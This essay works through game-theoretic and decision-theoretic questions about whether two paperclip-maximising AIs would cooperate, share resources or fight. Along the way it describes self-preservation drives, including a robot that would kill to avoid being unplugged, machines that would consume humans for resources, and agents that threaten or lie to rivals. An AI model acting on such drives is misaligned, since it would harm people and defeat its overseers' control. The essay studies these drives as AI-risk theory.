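# Would two paperclip maximisers cooperate? Identical goals, conflict and the argument about AI alignment

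## What is a paperclip maximiser, and when do two of them have the same goal?

A paperclip maximiser is an imagined artificial intelligence whose only goal is as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, described it in a 2003 paper, and it has since become a stock example, in writing about the dangers of advanced AI, of a very capable mind with a purpose no human would share. The story usually has only one such machine and focuses on what it does to humanity. People less often ask what two of them would do to each other. Sharing a goal would be a reason to expect them to get along, but whether they do share one depends on a detail that most versions of the example leave vague.

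Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Bostrom thought the first one would quite possibly have no rival. It could kill other agents, persuade them or block whatever they tried, so the goals its makers gave it would matter a great deal. Paperclips appear twice in the paper. The first time, they illustrate that a machine's motives need not resemble ours. Bostrom saw nothing implausible in a superintelligence that wants only to serve humanity, or in one whose sole goal is "to manufacture as many paperclips as possible" and which would resist any attempt to change that goal. The second time, they illustrate how this could happen by accident, without malice from the programmers or the machine. Well-meaning programmers make a big mistake in designing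 the goal system, and the machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Bostrom said that the choice of paperclips was arbitrary.

The same paper gives a reason to think about more than one maximiser. Bostrom pointed out that software minds are easy to copy, and that once the first exists, another costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it. He allowed that putting all the computing power into a single intellect might be more efficient, but he did not discuss how copies would treat each other.

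Who thought of the example first is unsettled. On 11 March 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of AI, sent a message to the Extropians mailing list, a discussion group for futurists, in which he mentioned in passing an intelligence devoted to "manufacturing an infinite number of paperclips". Bostrom presented his paper at a conference in Baden-Baden that opened on 28 July. That puts Yudkowsky ahead in public by more than four months, but authors finish conference papers well before they present them, so Bostrom may already have had the example in a draft in March. The two knew each other's work. Bostrom's paper cites two pieces by Yudkowsky and credits nobody for the paperclips. On the neuroscientist Sam Harris's podcast in 2018 Yudkowsky said that, as far as he knew, the idea was his, and in 2023 he offered 200 dollars to anyone who could find a still earlier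 message that he remembered writing. None seems to have surfaced. The edit history of the Alignment Forum's *Paperclip maximizer* page has the credit going first to Bostrom, then to conversations between the two men around 2003, then to Yudkowsky's mailing-list post. (Yudkowsky has also said that he had a different lesson in mind, which is why the entry now bears the name "squiggle maximizer".)

### Goals, means and numbers

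A utility function gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For someone who chooses between flats purely on rent, a lower rent gets a higher number. For a paperclip maximiser, the number is roughly how many paperclips there are. Doubling every number, or adding ten to each, doesn't change the agent's choices. So two agents have the same goal, in the sense used here, when their utility functions rank all outcomes, and all gambles over outcomes, in the same order.

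The gambles come in because an agent rarely knows what its actions will lead to. The standard way to handle this is to have it maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,U(w)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $w$ is a complete history of the world, $U(w)$ is the utility of that history, and $P(w \mid a)$ is the probability the agent assigns to $w$ if it does $a$. A maximiser choosing between a sure 100 paperclips and a fair coin toss for 300 takes the toss, because its expected number of paperclips is 150.

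*Paperclip maximizer*, a LessWrong reference page edited by Yudkowsky and others, gives a more exact version, in which utility is proportional to the number of paperclips times the number of seconds each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. A machine that scored a point for every paperclip ever made could keep gaining by melting down its stock and recasting it. A machine that counts clip-seconds would gain nothing from this and would lose the time the metal spends in the furnace. Both machines can be described as maximising paperclips, but they would want to run a shared factory differently.

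A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants for what it leads to. When a man runs for a bus to get home, catching the bus is an instrumental goal, and getting home is his final goal, or closer to one. For a paperclip maximiser, paperclips are the final goal, and steel, electricity and rockets are instrumental goals.

Arguments that use the example rely mainly on two claims about these goals. The first, which Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligence could, for example, devote itself to counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, which is narrower than what some philosophers mean by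 rationality. A philosopher who thinks any fully rational being would reject paperclips as a final goal can still accept the thesis, because a machine might lack that kind of rationality and still plan superbly. Bostrom granted some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how easily anyone could give a superintelligence a goal of their choosing.

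The other claim, instrumental convergence, is that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means. A machine that wants more decimals of pi and a machine that wants more paperclips can both use energy and computers, and both will probably get further if nobody switches them off. The means Bostrom lists are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He noted that even an agent that wanted just 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really were 32. Yudkowsky, in a list of propositions that Econlib (2016) published, explained the danger to people as an opportunity cost: a human body contains atoms that could have been paperclips, so leaving the human alive means having fewer paperclips.

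Writers on AI risk normally use the two theses to explain why a machine whose goal is unlike ours would come into conflict with us. Applied to two paperclip maximisers, the theses predict that both will go after the same steel, but whether either would mind the other getting it is a separate question.

### Same code, different goals

Write $C(w)$ for the number of all the paperclips in a world history $w$. Write $C_A(w)$ for the number that belong to agent A, and $C_B(w)$ for the number that belong to agent B. Suppose that only three histories are possible and that no paperclips belong to anyone else:

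| History | $C_A$ | $C_B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w_1$ | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| $w_2$ | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| $w_3$ | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |

If A and B both maximise $C$, they both rank $w_3$ first and are indifferent between $w_1$ and $w_2$. If A maximises $C_A$ and B maximises $C_B$, A ranks the worlds $w_1$, $w_3$, $w_2$, and B ranks them in reverse. A and B may still be running byte-for-byte identical programs.

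Two machines can run the same program and still have different goals, because a program can contain a term that refers to whichever machine is running it. Suppose the shared program scores a history $w$ by $u(w, \text{self})$, the number of paperclips in $w$ that belong to *self*. On A's hardware, *self* refers to A and the score is $C_A(w)$. On B's hardware, it refers to B and the score is $C_B(w)$. A utility function is a rule that assigns numbers to outcomes, so the two machines have different utility functions even though the text of their program is the same. Similarly, two strangers running for the last taxi may both think "I want that taxi", but they are in conflict because "I" refers to a different person in each case. Two strangers who both want the old cinema to stay open want the same outcome, so they can sign the same petition.

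Philosophers call a goal like $C$ agent-neutral, because one can state it without mentioning who holds it. A goal like $C_A$ is agent-relative, or indexical, because the agent needs a word such as "I" or "mine" to state it, whose reference depends on who uses it.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Re: Ethics was In defense of physics*, argued that a mind spread over enormous distances, if it wanted paperclips, would have no conflict with far-off parts of itself that also wanted paperclips. The parts would learn different things and adjust their actions, but their goal would stay the same. Humans also share some goals in this way, he thought, when the brain stores the goal "in non-deictic form", meaning without a variable that stands for *this one here*. His example was a workable plan to turn Toronto into Lothlórien, Tolkien's city in the trees, which he expected to have wide support in the city for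 reasons other than kinship. Human genes give nearly everyone a liking for certain surroundings, and that liking makes no reference to the person who has it. Hunger does make such a reference, so two brothers with one sandwich each want it in their own stomach, even though they share far more recent ancestry than two random Torontonians do.

Machines that run identical software can still have different goals. In the blog post *Let's make paperclips!*, Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, imagines a civilisation of paperclip-making agents and suggests that if they all ran identical software, which he likens to shared DNA, "they might cooperate almost perfectly". He may be right, and if the software counts all paperclips, the agents have no conflict over ends. But if it counts only the paperclips of the machine running it, a thousand copies have a thousand different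 goals, and any cooperation among them needs another explanation.

### What the published versions say

Bostrom's 2003 phrase, "to manufacture" paperclips, doesn't specify who must manufacture them. On a strict reading, the machine must make them itself, and paperclips from a rival's factory don't count. That would be yet another utility function, which counts the paperclips A has made, whoever ends up with them. On a loose reading, it only matters that paperclips get made. Later in the paper, Bostrom describes a top goal that is simply the manufacturing of paperclips, which fits the loose reading better. In his 2012 wording, the machine maximises the total number of paperclips "in its future lightcone", the region that a signal leaving the machine could ever reach. This total includes paperclips regardless of who makes or owns them, but the region depends on where the machine is. A machine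 in a distant galaxy has a different light cone and would give no weight to paperclips outside it. Two machines on one planet have almost the same light cone, so their goals are almost the same too.

The old LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer* entry describes an explicitly agent-relative goal, which is to maximise the number of paperclips "in its collection". A maximiser of about human intelligence might collect paperclips, earn money to buy them, or start to manufacture them. Whether a maximiser collects or buys paperclips is a good test of which goal an author has in mind. If A buys a paperclip that was in a stranger's desk drawer, $C_A$ goes up by one but $C$ doesn't change. A maximiser of $C$ would therefore need an indirect reason to buy it, such as its purchases leading a factory to make more. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, a popular retelling on the website of Cambridge's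 Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, gives the goal as "getting as many paper clips as possible", and its machine is ready to steal them. Stealing makes little sense for an agent that only cares how many paperclips exist, unless the owner was about to melt them down.

LessWrong's later entry, *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, uses both versions without comment. It opens with an AI that might maximise the number of paperclip-shaped objects "in the universe", but a few paragraphs later the objects are again in the AI's collection. Yudkowsky's reference page is the least ambiguous of these texts. Its maximiser takes the action it believes will lead to "the greatest number of paperclips existing", regardless of who made or owns them.

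The difference between $C_A$ and $C$ hardly matters for Bostrom's original purpose, because he was picturing a first superintelligence with no rivals. Such a machine ends up owning almost every paperclip, so $C_A$ and $C$ are nearly equal and recommend nearly the same plans, with the same outcome for the people in its way. The two goals recommend different plans once there is a second machine, B. If A maximises $C$, a paperclip from B's factory counts exactly as much as one from its own, and B's survival is useful to A for the same reason that A's own survival is. If A maximises $C_A$, B's factory uses up wire that A could have had.

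In a 2012 paper, Bostrom pointed out that software can move between bodies and make exact duplicates of itself, so preserving one particular machine need not be an important instrumental goal for it. He suggested that, for some purposes, it might be better to tell such agents apart by their final values than by their bodies or memories. Counted that way, two maximisers of $C$ are close to being one agent in two places, while two maximisers of "my own paperclips" are still two agents, however alike they are. If A copies itself, the goal of maximising "my own paperclips" does not settle whether the copy's paperclips belong to A. The programmer has to decide that or accept whatever the program happens to do.

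Two agents with the same goal can still prefer different actions, because expected utility depends on probabilities as well as utilities, and agents with the same $U$ may have different $P$. Suppose that A and B both maximise $C$ and have one rocket between them. A trip to the Moon will yield metal for five million paperclips. A trip to a certain asteroid will yield metal for ten million if the asteroid is mostly iron and none if it is not. A has studied the asteroid through a good telescope and puts the chance of iron at 80 per cent, so it expects eight million paperclips from the asteroid on average and prefers to go there. B has only an old catalogue and puts the chance at 30 per cent, so it expects three million and prefers the Moon. Identical programs can easily disagree in this way if they have seen different evidence. They may end up with fewer paperclips as a result, but their disagreement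 is about the asteroid, and B could in principle resolve it by looking through A's telescope. If each instead wanted the metal for its own paperclips, they could agree on every fact about the asteroid and still both want the rocket.

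## Would two agents that want the same paperclips fight over scarce resources?

Suppose that A and B both maximise $C$, the total number of paperclips, whoever makes or owns them. Suppose also that they have the same beliefs about the world, and that each knows the other's goal, abilities and plans. Instrumental convergence implies that both will go after the nearest steel, but they would have no reason to fight over it, however scarce it is. Real machines are unlikely to know each other this well, but the case separates the effect of a shared goal from the effects of ignorance and mistrust.

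### When do two agents have a conflict of interest?

Kampik, Nieves and Lindgren (2019), in *Empathic Autonomous Agents*, define a conflict of interests as a situation in which no combination of possible actions maximises every agent's utility. Their example is two vehicles coming to a bottleneck that only one can pass at a time. Each vehicle scores 1 if it goes first. A scores 0.9 if it waits for B, and B scores 0.8 if it waits for A, which is slower. If both wait forever they score nothing, and a crash is infinitely bad for both. Each vehicle does best by going first, so they have a conflict, though a mild one.

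If the road is just as narrow but each vehicle tries to maximise the sum of the two scores, the conflict disappears. The sum is 1.8 if A goes first and 1.9 if B goes first, so both vehicles want B to go first.

The same thing happens with paperclips. Write $(a,b)$ for a joint plan, in which A does $a$ and B does $b$. The expected utility of the plan is

$$u_A(a,b) = \sum_w P(w \mid a,b)\,C(w) = u_B(a,b)$$

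Both agents assign the same probabilities because they have the same beliefs, and $C$ is the same for both because they have the same goal. So $u_A$ and $u_B$ are the same function, and any plan that maximises it is best for both agents. If such a plan exists, as it must when the agents choose among finitely many plans, they have no conflict of interest by Kampik and colleagues' definition.

The equation implies more than the definition requires, because A and B rank all plans the same way and don't just agree on the best one. A shortage rules out some plans, but two maximisers of $C$ will still agree on the best of those that remain. Agents that agree only on the best plan may disagree once a shortage rules it out. For example, suppose two agents each want their own clips and can each bend at most 50 tonnes of steel. They would agree to split 100 tonnes evenly, but would disagree about how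 to split 60.

Game theorists call a situation in which two agents have the same goal a common-payoff game. The textbook *Multiagent Systems* (Shoham and Leyton-Brown, 2009) defines it as a game in which every combination of actions gives all the players the same payoff. Zero-sum games, in which one player gains whatever the other loses, are the opposite extreme. The lecture slides *Examples of Games* (Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham) describe common-payoff games as pure coordination and zero-sum games as pure competition.

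### A hundred tonnes of steel

Suppose there are 100 tonnes of steel. A makes 900,000 clips from a tonne, and B, whose machines waste more, makes 600,000. A war between them would ruin 30 per cent of the steel and leave the rest to the winner. The last column shows the same outcomes for a world with only 10 tonnes.

| What happens to the steel | Clips from 100 tonnes | Clips from 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
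| A gets all of it | 90 million | 9 million |
| A and B get half each | 75 million | 7.5 million |
| They fight and A wins | 63 million | 6.3 million |
| B gets all of it | 60 million | 6 million |
| They fight and B wins | 42 million | 4.2 million |

Both agents rank the outcomes in the order of the table. B most prefers the outcome in which it gets no steel, because it wants steel only as a way of getting paperclips, and A gets more paperclips out of the steel than B would.

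Both agents would consider a war that A wins slightly better than B keeping everything. So if B were unable to let go of the steel, it would want A to attack and would hope to lose quickly. But normally B can just hand the steel over, which gives 90 million clips instead of 63 million. In any war between these two, the loser could likewise give up at the start whatever it would end up losing, before the fighting destroys anything. Most losers would be giving up something they want, but B would not, because it values A's clips as much as its own.

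With 10 tonnes the order stays the same, but scarcer steel gives A and B a stronger reason to keep the peace, because waste matters more. If there were more steel than they could ever bend, a war that ruined 30 tonnes might not reduce the number of clips they made. When steel is the limit, each ruined tonne means up to 900,000 fewer clips, which is a tenth of all the clips there could be if the world has only 10 tonnes.

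Giving everything to A is best only because A can use it all. If A's machines could handle just 60 tonnes before the deadline, the best plan would give A 60 tonnes, to make 54 million clips, and B the other 40, to make 24 million. In general, the next tonne should go to whichever agent will make more clips from it, and the two agents will agree on which one that is.

### Could pursuing the shared goal backfire?

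A and B still act separately, and people who act separately can defeat their own purposes. In the philosopher Derek Parfit's version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but they get ten years each if both confess and only two each if both stay silent. One might worry that two maximisers of $C$ could likewise end up with fewer paperclips because both pursued paperclips.

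Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argued that this can't happen to agents with common aims. He defined successfully following a theory about how to act as doing whichever available act best achieves the aims the theory gives you. He called a theory "directly collectively self-defeating" if a group who successfully follow it are certain to achieve their aims less well than if none of them had followed it, or if they can best achieve those aims only by not following it.

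Now suppose that A and B, by what they do, bring about the best possible outcome. Then neither could have made the outcome better by doing something else. So each of them did the best of the acts open to it, which is just what successfully following the theory means. It can't be true, then, that they had to disobey the theory to get the best outcome, or that obeying it was certain to give them something worse. In symbols, if $(a^*,b^*)$ is the best joint plan and $U$ is the common utility, then

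$$U(a^*,b^*) \ge U(a,b^*) \quad\text{and}\quad U(a^*,b^*) \ge U(a^*,b)$$

for every other act $a$ of A's and $b$ of B's. Neither agent can gain by departing from the plan. For the prisoners this fails. They do well if both stay silent, but then each of them could go free by confessing.

Parfit noted that the argument also covers theories with several principles, including principles about fair distribution, as long as everyone ends up agreeing on which outcomes are better. The same therefore holds for two agents that both want the world's paperclips spread evenly over the continents. He also gave a parallel argument about one person at different times. If my aim on both Monday and Tuesday is that my life as a whole go well, I can't make it go worse by succeeding on both days in doing what is best for it. The relation between two maximisers of $C$ is roughly the same as the relation between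 one maximiser today and that same maximiser tomorrow.

The argument shows that a common aim won't steer A and B away from the best outcome, but not that they will reach it. Parfit pointed out that two agents can each make the best reply to what the other does and still end up with an outcome that both think mediocre. A and B can avoid this by agreeing on a plan, but they still have to find a good one. *On the NP-Completeness of Finding an Optimal Strategy in Games* shows that this can be hard even in very simple common-payoff games, in which chance moves first and each player then moves once. Deciding whether some joint strategy has an expected payoff above a given level is NP-complete in these games, so nobody knows a method that is fast on all large cases. A single planner in charge of both machines would face the same calculation.

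### Sharing without bargaining

People bargain over steel because some divisions are better for one side and worse for the other. No division is like that for A and B, so neither has a concession to extract. Threats don't work either. If B threatened to dump ten tonnes in the sea unless it got half the pile, A would know that dumping the steel would mean 9 million fewer clips, which B wants to avoid as much as A does.

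The agents also have no need to pay each other. We pay people mostly to do things they wouldn't otherwise do, but B will haul steel for A unpaid if that is how B can add the most paperclips. Economists have a theory of teams, which Radner (2018) defines as groups of decision-makers who have common interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may have different information. A and B are the easiest kind of team because they also have the same information.

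Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, wrote of the usual team problems that "there is no incentive problem since there is no conflict of interest". He asked how the head of a firm could get managers to behave like a team when they don't share the firm's goal. A manager whose pay depends on one division's profit may gain by lying to head office, because head office uses the managers' reports to make decisions that affect each division's profit. A familiar remedy, which Groves discusses, is profit-sharing, where everyone gets a fixed salary plus a fixed fraction of the whole firm's profit, so each manager's pay goes up exactly when the firm does better. Two maximisers of $C$ already share a goal, so they don't need a payment scheme to align them. B would gain nothing by exaggerating its skill. If it convinced A that it could make a million clips from a tonne, and so got the whole pile, there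 would be 60 million clips instead of 90 million.

A and B would still hand things to each other and divide up the work. Suppose that the steel lies in scrapyards and they have an eight-hour shift. In an hour, A can haul 4 tonnes or bend 4 tonnes, and B can haul 3 tonnes or bend 1. If each works alone, A spends half the shift hauling and half bending, and makes 14.4 million clips from 16 tonnes. B hauls for two hours, bends for six, and makes 3.6 million from 6 tonnes, which brings the total to 18 million. But if B only hauls, while A hauls for one hour and bends for seven, they get through 28 tonnes and make 25.2 million clips. A is faster at both jobs, but B is nearly as fast at hauling, so B should haul. B then gives A all 24 tonnes it hauls and makes no clips itself, which suits B because more clips get made in total.

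A team with a shared goal can still use prices, even if nobody pays them. *Allocation of Resources in a Team* (Groves and Radner, 1972) models a resource manager who knows how much of a scarce material there is and several enterprise managers who each know their own production process. All of them want the largest expected total output, and the paper suggests thinking of them as computers programmed for that purpose. The resource manager announces a price, and the enterprises reply with the quantities they would demand at it. Under the paper's assumptions about production, this one exchange leads to results as good as if the enterprises had sent the resource manager everything they knew. As the number of enterprises grows, the percentage loss compared with telling everyone everything shrinks towards zero. The price is a short message about how scarce the material is, and the enterprises'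 best decisions generally don't maximise their profits at any single price common to all of them. A and B already know everything relevant and could do without the message, but a thousand maximisers scattered over a continent might find it useful.

### When would B agree to become paperclips?

Suppose B's body contains 20 tonnes of usable steel, enough for A to make 18 million clips. If A can bend the whole 100-tonne pile by itself, and B has nothing else to do, then dismantling B raises the total from 90 million clips to 108 million. B ranks outcomes by the total, so B also prefers to be dismantled.

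In general, B would agree if its material would yield more clips than its further work would add. B's work adds the difference between the total with B and the total without it, which may be much less than what B produces. If A would otherwise have bent the same steel with less waste, B could bend steel all day and add nothing. In the scrapyard, A makes all the clips, but B's hauling raises the daily total from the 14.4 million that A could make alone to 25.2 million, so B adds 10.8 million clips a day.

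There is also the question of when. If the agents care only about how many clips exist at the very end, A loses nothing by waiting. B should go on working as long as it adds even one clip, and go into the furnace at the last moment. It is different if they care how long each clip lasts, like the maximiser on Yudkowsky's reference page that counts clip-seconds. Let $M$ be the number of clips in B's body, $r$ the number that B's work adds per day, and $T$ the number of days until the end. If B works for $s$ days and A then converts it at once, B's contribution in clip-days is

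$$V(s) = \int_0^s r\,(T-t)\,dt + M\,(T-s)$$

The integral counts the clips from B's work, since a clip made at time $t$ lasts for the remaining $T-t$ days. The other term counts the clips from B's body. Differentiating gives

$$V'(s) = r\,(T-s) - M$$

so it pays to keep B working as long as $r(T-s)$, the number of clips its work could still add, is greater than $M$. With $M$ at 18 million and $r$ at 10.8 million a day, the time to dismantle B comes about 1.7 days before the end. If the scrapyards run out sooner, $r$ drops to zero and the time comes then.

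The rule applies to A too, except that one machine has to remain to bend the last wire. If A weighs as much as B, it makes sense to keep A, because B could make only 12 million clips from A's body.

This seems to contradict the claim that machines with almost any goal will try to survive. Steve Omohundro's *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) illustrates that claim with a robot that wants only to play and win at chess. If someone unplugs the robot, it can't play any more chess, so it has a reason to prevent this, if necessary by killing the person. But it has this reason only if there will be less of what it wants once it is gone. If it wanted games of chess to be won by anyone, and an equally good robot were ready to take over its board, it would have no reason to resist. Similarly, B will resist a human who wants to scrap it to build a bridge, but it won't resist A.

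The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* suggests an exception to the usual drives. If two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may decide to destroy itself so that the stronger one can control the universe. But being less capable isn't reason enough. B is worse than A at everything in the scrapyard and is still worth keeping. B should destroy itself only when its steel, or the electricity it runs on, would make more paperclips elsewhere.

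A dismantling B differs from A winning a war, though the two might look the same from a distance. An agent fighting for its life spends steel on armour and wrecks what it can't hold, while an agent that wants A to dismantle it switches off its defences, passes on what it knows and drives itself to the furnace. If B goes willingly, A has 120 tonnes to work with and makes 108 million clips. If they fight, and the war ruins 30 of the 120 tonnes, A makes 81 million. The two cases would also differ if B's work became worth more than its steel, because A would then leave B alone, and would repair it if it broke down.

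### Minds that would put the goal before themselves

Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) describes a more realistic version of the same attitude. A whole brain emulation is software that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work, and anyone with the hardware could copy it. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims, and argues that such groups would outcompete emulations that cared mainly about themselves.

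The advantage comes largely from being able to delete copies without resistance. People work far below their best when they are tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism could save an emulation's state at its peak, start a copy from that state for each short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. A superorganism could also test different training methods on thousands or millions of copies, keep the best copies and delete the rest. Self-concerned emulations would rather escape than take part. If emulations became so easy to copy that wages fell to the cost of running them, even a modest advantage could leave the self-concerned ones unable to pay for their hardware.

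Members of a superorganism needn't resemble paperclip maximisers. Shulman said that the basis of their willingness to be deleted "is not essential". Some might believe that they survive as long as a close enough copy does, so that deletion is no worse than losing the memory of one evening. Others might expect to die, and accept it as a soldier does. A maximiser of $C$ has a simpler reason, because it values its own survival only as a means of increasing $C$. In a 2010 talk at Oxford, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman extended the argument from emulations to intelligent programs in general.

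Such a group, though peaceful internally, may be more dangerous to outsiders. Shulman imagined two powers, either of which could destroy the other with a first strike but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants to the retaliation. A 90 per cent chance of death would be terrible for self-concerned individuals, but a superorganism could replace its members as soon as it had built new hardware, so the loss would be no worse for it than its routine daily deletions of members.

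The economist Robin Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*. He thought that getting large numbers of minds to share values, and to keep sharing them, could be expensive, and that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". He also thought that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of the same gains. An emulation could agree, before anyone created it, that its life would end when it could no longer pay its way. It might later change its mind and have to be forced, but Hanson answered that emulations would need a system of property rights anyway, to stop other people's copies from robbing or enslaving them, and that applying it among one's own copies would cost little extra. His doubts about cost don't apply to A and B, who share a goal by assumption, but they are a serious reason to doubt that agents like A and B would often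 exist. He was probably also right that orderly deletion doesn't require a shared goal. But somebody would have to be able to enforce the contract on an emulation that wants to live, whereas B would go to the furnace without being forced.

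## What changes if each agent wants its own paperclips?

If A maximises $C_A$ and B maximises $C_B$, B won't drive itself to the furnace, because the 18 million clips A could make from B's body would be A's clips, and B puts no value on those. The two machines may still run the same program, since *self* refers to whichever machine is running it. A commenter on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) compared this to a file offset, a number that tells a computer where in its storage to find some data. The same number copied to another computer leads to different data.

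### Three ways to build a selfish agent

Dai, a computer engineer who writes about decision theory, described three designs for a selfish agent. In the first, the agent's utility depends only on its own perceptions, as in AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent. A paperclip version might want the counter on its own warehouse door to show the highest possible number.

In the second design, a fixed rule assigns a utility to each state of the world, and the rule includes a description of the agent detailed enough to identify it uniquely. Such an agent might want paperclips for "the machine assembled in Leeds on 4 May from the following parts".

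In the third, utility also depends on the world, but the rule changes as the agent learns. The agent starts out caring about everyone, but each time it observes something, it stops caring about anyone who hasn't observed the same thing, so it soon cares only about itself.

Dai thought that agents of the first and third kinds would want to change their own design. He based this on a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for 100 paperclips. On heads, it gives the agent 1,000 if the agent would have handed over the 100 on tails. Before the toss, an agent that would hand them over can expect to gain 450 clips on average. But once an agent of the first kind has seen tails, it can only lose clips by agreeing, so it refuses. The third kind also refuses, because after seeing tails it no longer cares about a version of itself that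 saw heads. Before the toss, either agent would therefore do better to turn itself into one that would hand over the clips.

One reader doubted that the puzzle has a right answer, and got a simpler case in reply. An agent is about to be copied, and afterwards one of the two copies will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Put paperclips in place of pleasure, and suppose the agent thinks it equally likely to turn out to be either copy. If the chooser takes the one clip, the agent can expect half a clip on average. If the chooser gives the other copy two, the agent can expect one. So beforehand it hopes that the chooser will be generous. Afterwards the chooser knows which copy it is, and generosity would get it nothing, so it takes the one clip. (Whether it should be moved by the thought that the other copy would reason the same way is a separate question.)

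The agent can foresee all this, so it has a reason to change its goal before it is copied. After the copying it is too late, because the chooser would lose a clip by changing its goal.

Dai noted that an agent of the third kind would want to freeze its current values, which would turn it into an agent of the second kind. Suppose it does this just before it is copied. If the description in its frozen goal fits both copies, each wants clips for both. If the description fits only the original machine, both want clips for the original. Either way, the copies rank all outcomes in the same order. Copies of one program end up with opposed goals only if the program determines separately on each machine what *self* refers to.

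Freezing its values doesn't make an agent care again about machines it has already stopped caring about. If A and B left the same production line a year ago and have seen different things since, each would freeze a goal that excludes the other. Dai pointed out that a human might instead decide that the narrowing was a mistake and restore the values they had before it. Someone who restored the values they had before their first observation would no longer be selfish. But an agent that judges this change by its present goal has no reason to make it.

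### Are selfish clones bound to be misaligned?

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) offers a theorem about selfish clones, called "misaligned embodiment". The paper describes cloning that happens by accident, either because a program moves across a network and the original isn't deleted, or because a system spread over several computers loses the connection between its parts, each of which has the full code. The paper calls the code the type and each running instance a token.

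The key concept in their account is the agent's locus of self, the largest set containing all the information that goes into its reward. An agent is self-interested if all this information is inside its own body. The locus could also be every copy of the program, a family or nation, one particular master, or everything. Two agents mirror rewards if they calculate identical rewards from shared, objective information alone, such as a single public count of the world's paperclips.

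The theorem is that if a self-interested agent A is mistakenly cloned into B, neither can perfectly control the other. Brcic and Yampolskiy define control as influencing a system to bring about the states one wants. A and B have the same abilities, and each wants the same scarce resource for itself. So B won't carry out A's orders, whether it interprets them literally or with common sense, and A can't count on B to work out what A really wants and do it.

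Brcic and Yampolskiy label their proof a sketch, and it establishes less than the theorem's name suggests. They conclude only that control in which B serves A's intentions "is not guaranteed", and they allow that B may sometimes be open to A's influence. Agents can live side by side without perfectly controlling each other, as most neighbours do. The proof also doesn't compare what the clones would get by fighting over R with what they would get by sharing it. Yet the paper's definition of alignment within a group requires each member to do at least as well when they work together as when some of them act self-interestedly. Two selfish clones could meet that definition if they would lose enough by fighting. So the argument shows that a clone may turn out to be a rival and that a programmer shouldn't rely on cloning to produce an ally, but it doesn't show that the clones must fight.

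As a remedy, Brcic and Yampolskiy suggest a locus of self that expands to include new clones. A might want paperclips for every machine that runs its program. It would then need to recognise those machines, and it might mistake an impostor for one of them.

### What is a war worth?

Suppose A and B are equally strong and there are 100 tonnes of steel. A war would destroy 20 tonnes and leave the other 80 to the winner, so each agent would get 40 tonnes on average by fighting. If each values steel in proportion to its quantity, any split that gives both more than 40 tonnes is better for both than war.

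Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, set out a model that covers such cases. Let $p$ be A's chance of winning, $d$ the fraction of the steel that a war destroys, and $x$ the fraction that A gets in a peaceful split. A prefers the split if $x > p(1-d)$, and B prefers it if $1-x > (1-p)(1-d)$. Both conditions hold when

$$p(1-d) < x < p(1-d) + d$$

The gap between the two limits, called the bargaining range, has width $d$, the amount of waste that an agreement would avoid. In the example, it runs from 40 to 60 tonnes for A. If A had a 75 per cent chance of winning, it would run from 60 to 80. A stronger agent can therefore hold out for more, but the width of the range stays the same.

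The political scientist James Fearon drew a general lesson from this kind of model in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War always wastes something, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on the outcome they expected, without the waste. An explanation of a war between rational opponents therefore has to show what kept them from agreeing, not just that each had something to gain from winning.

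A and B can do even better than splitting the steel. With 50 tonnes each, B could make 30 million clips alone, at 600,000 per tonne, while A could make 45 million from B's share. So B might give its steel to A in return for 37 million finished clips, leaving A with the other 8 million. Together they get 90 million clips, as two maximisers of $C$ would, but they have to bargain over the extra 15 million. B has a reason to exaggerate its skill, because the more it could have made alone, the more it can ask for. If each agent counted only the clips it had made itself, A couldn't trade clips for B's steel.

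Threats become useful too. A loses nothing if B's clips melt, so it can threaten to melt them unless B gives up some steel. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how groups with different values might share the far future, treats threats as one of the main dangers of bargaining between them. A victim that gives in may still be worse off than if the other side had never existed.

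### Why they might fight all the same

Fearon thought that two things could plausibly stop rational opponents from finding a peaceful bargain, and a third could in principle.

The first is private information, together with a reason to lie about it. If A and B each put their own chance of winning at 65 per cent, each expects 52 tonnes from a war, and no split of 100 tonnes can give 52 to both. Fearon argued that two rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate, so they must disagree because one knows something the other doesn't. Two copies may start out knowing the same things, but A soon knows how many drones it has built and B doesn't. A could tell B, but B knows that A would claim to have many drones whatever the truth, to get more steel.

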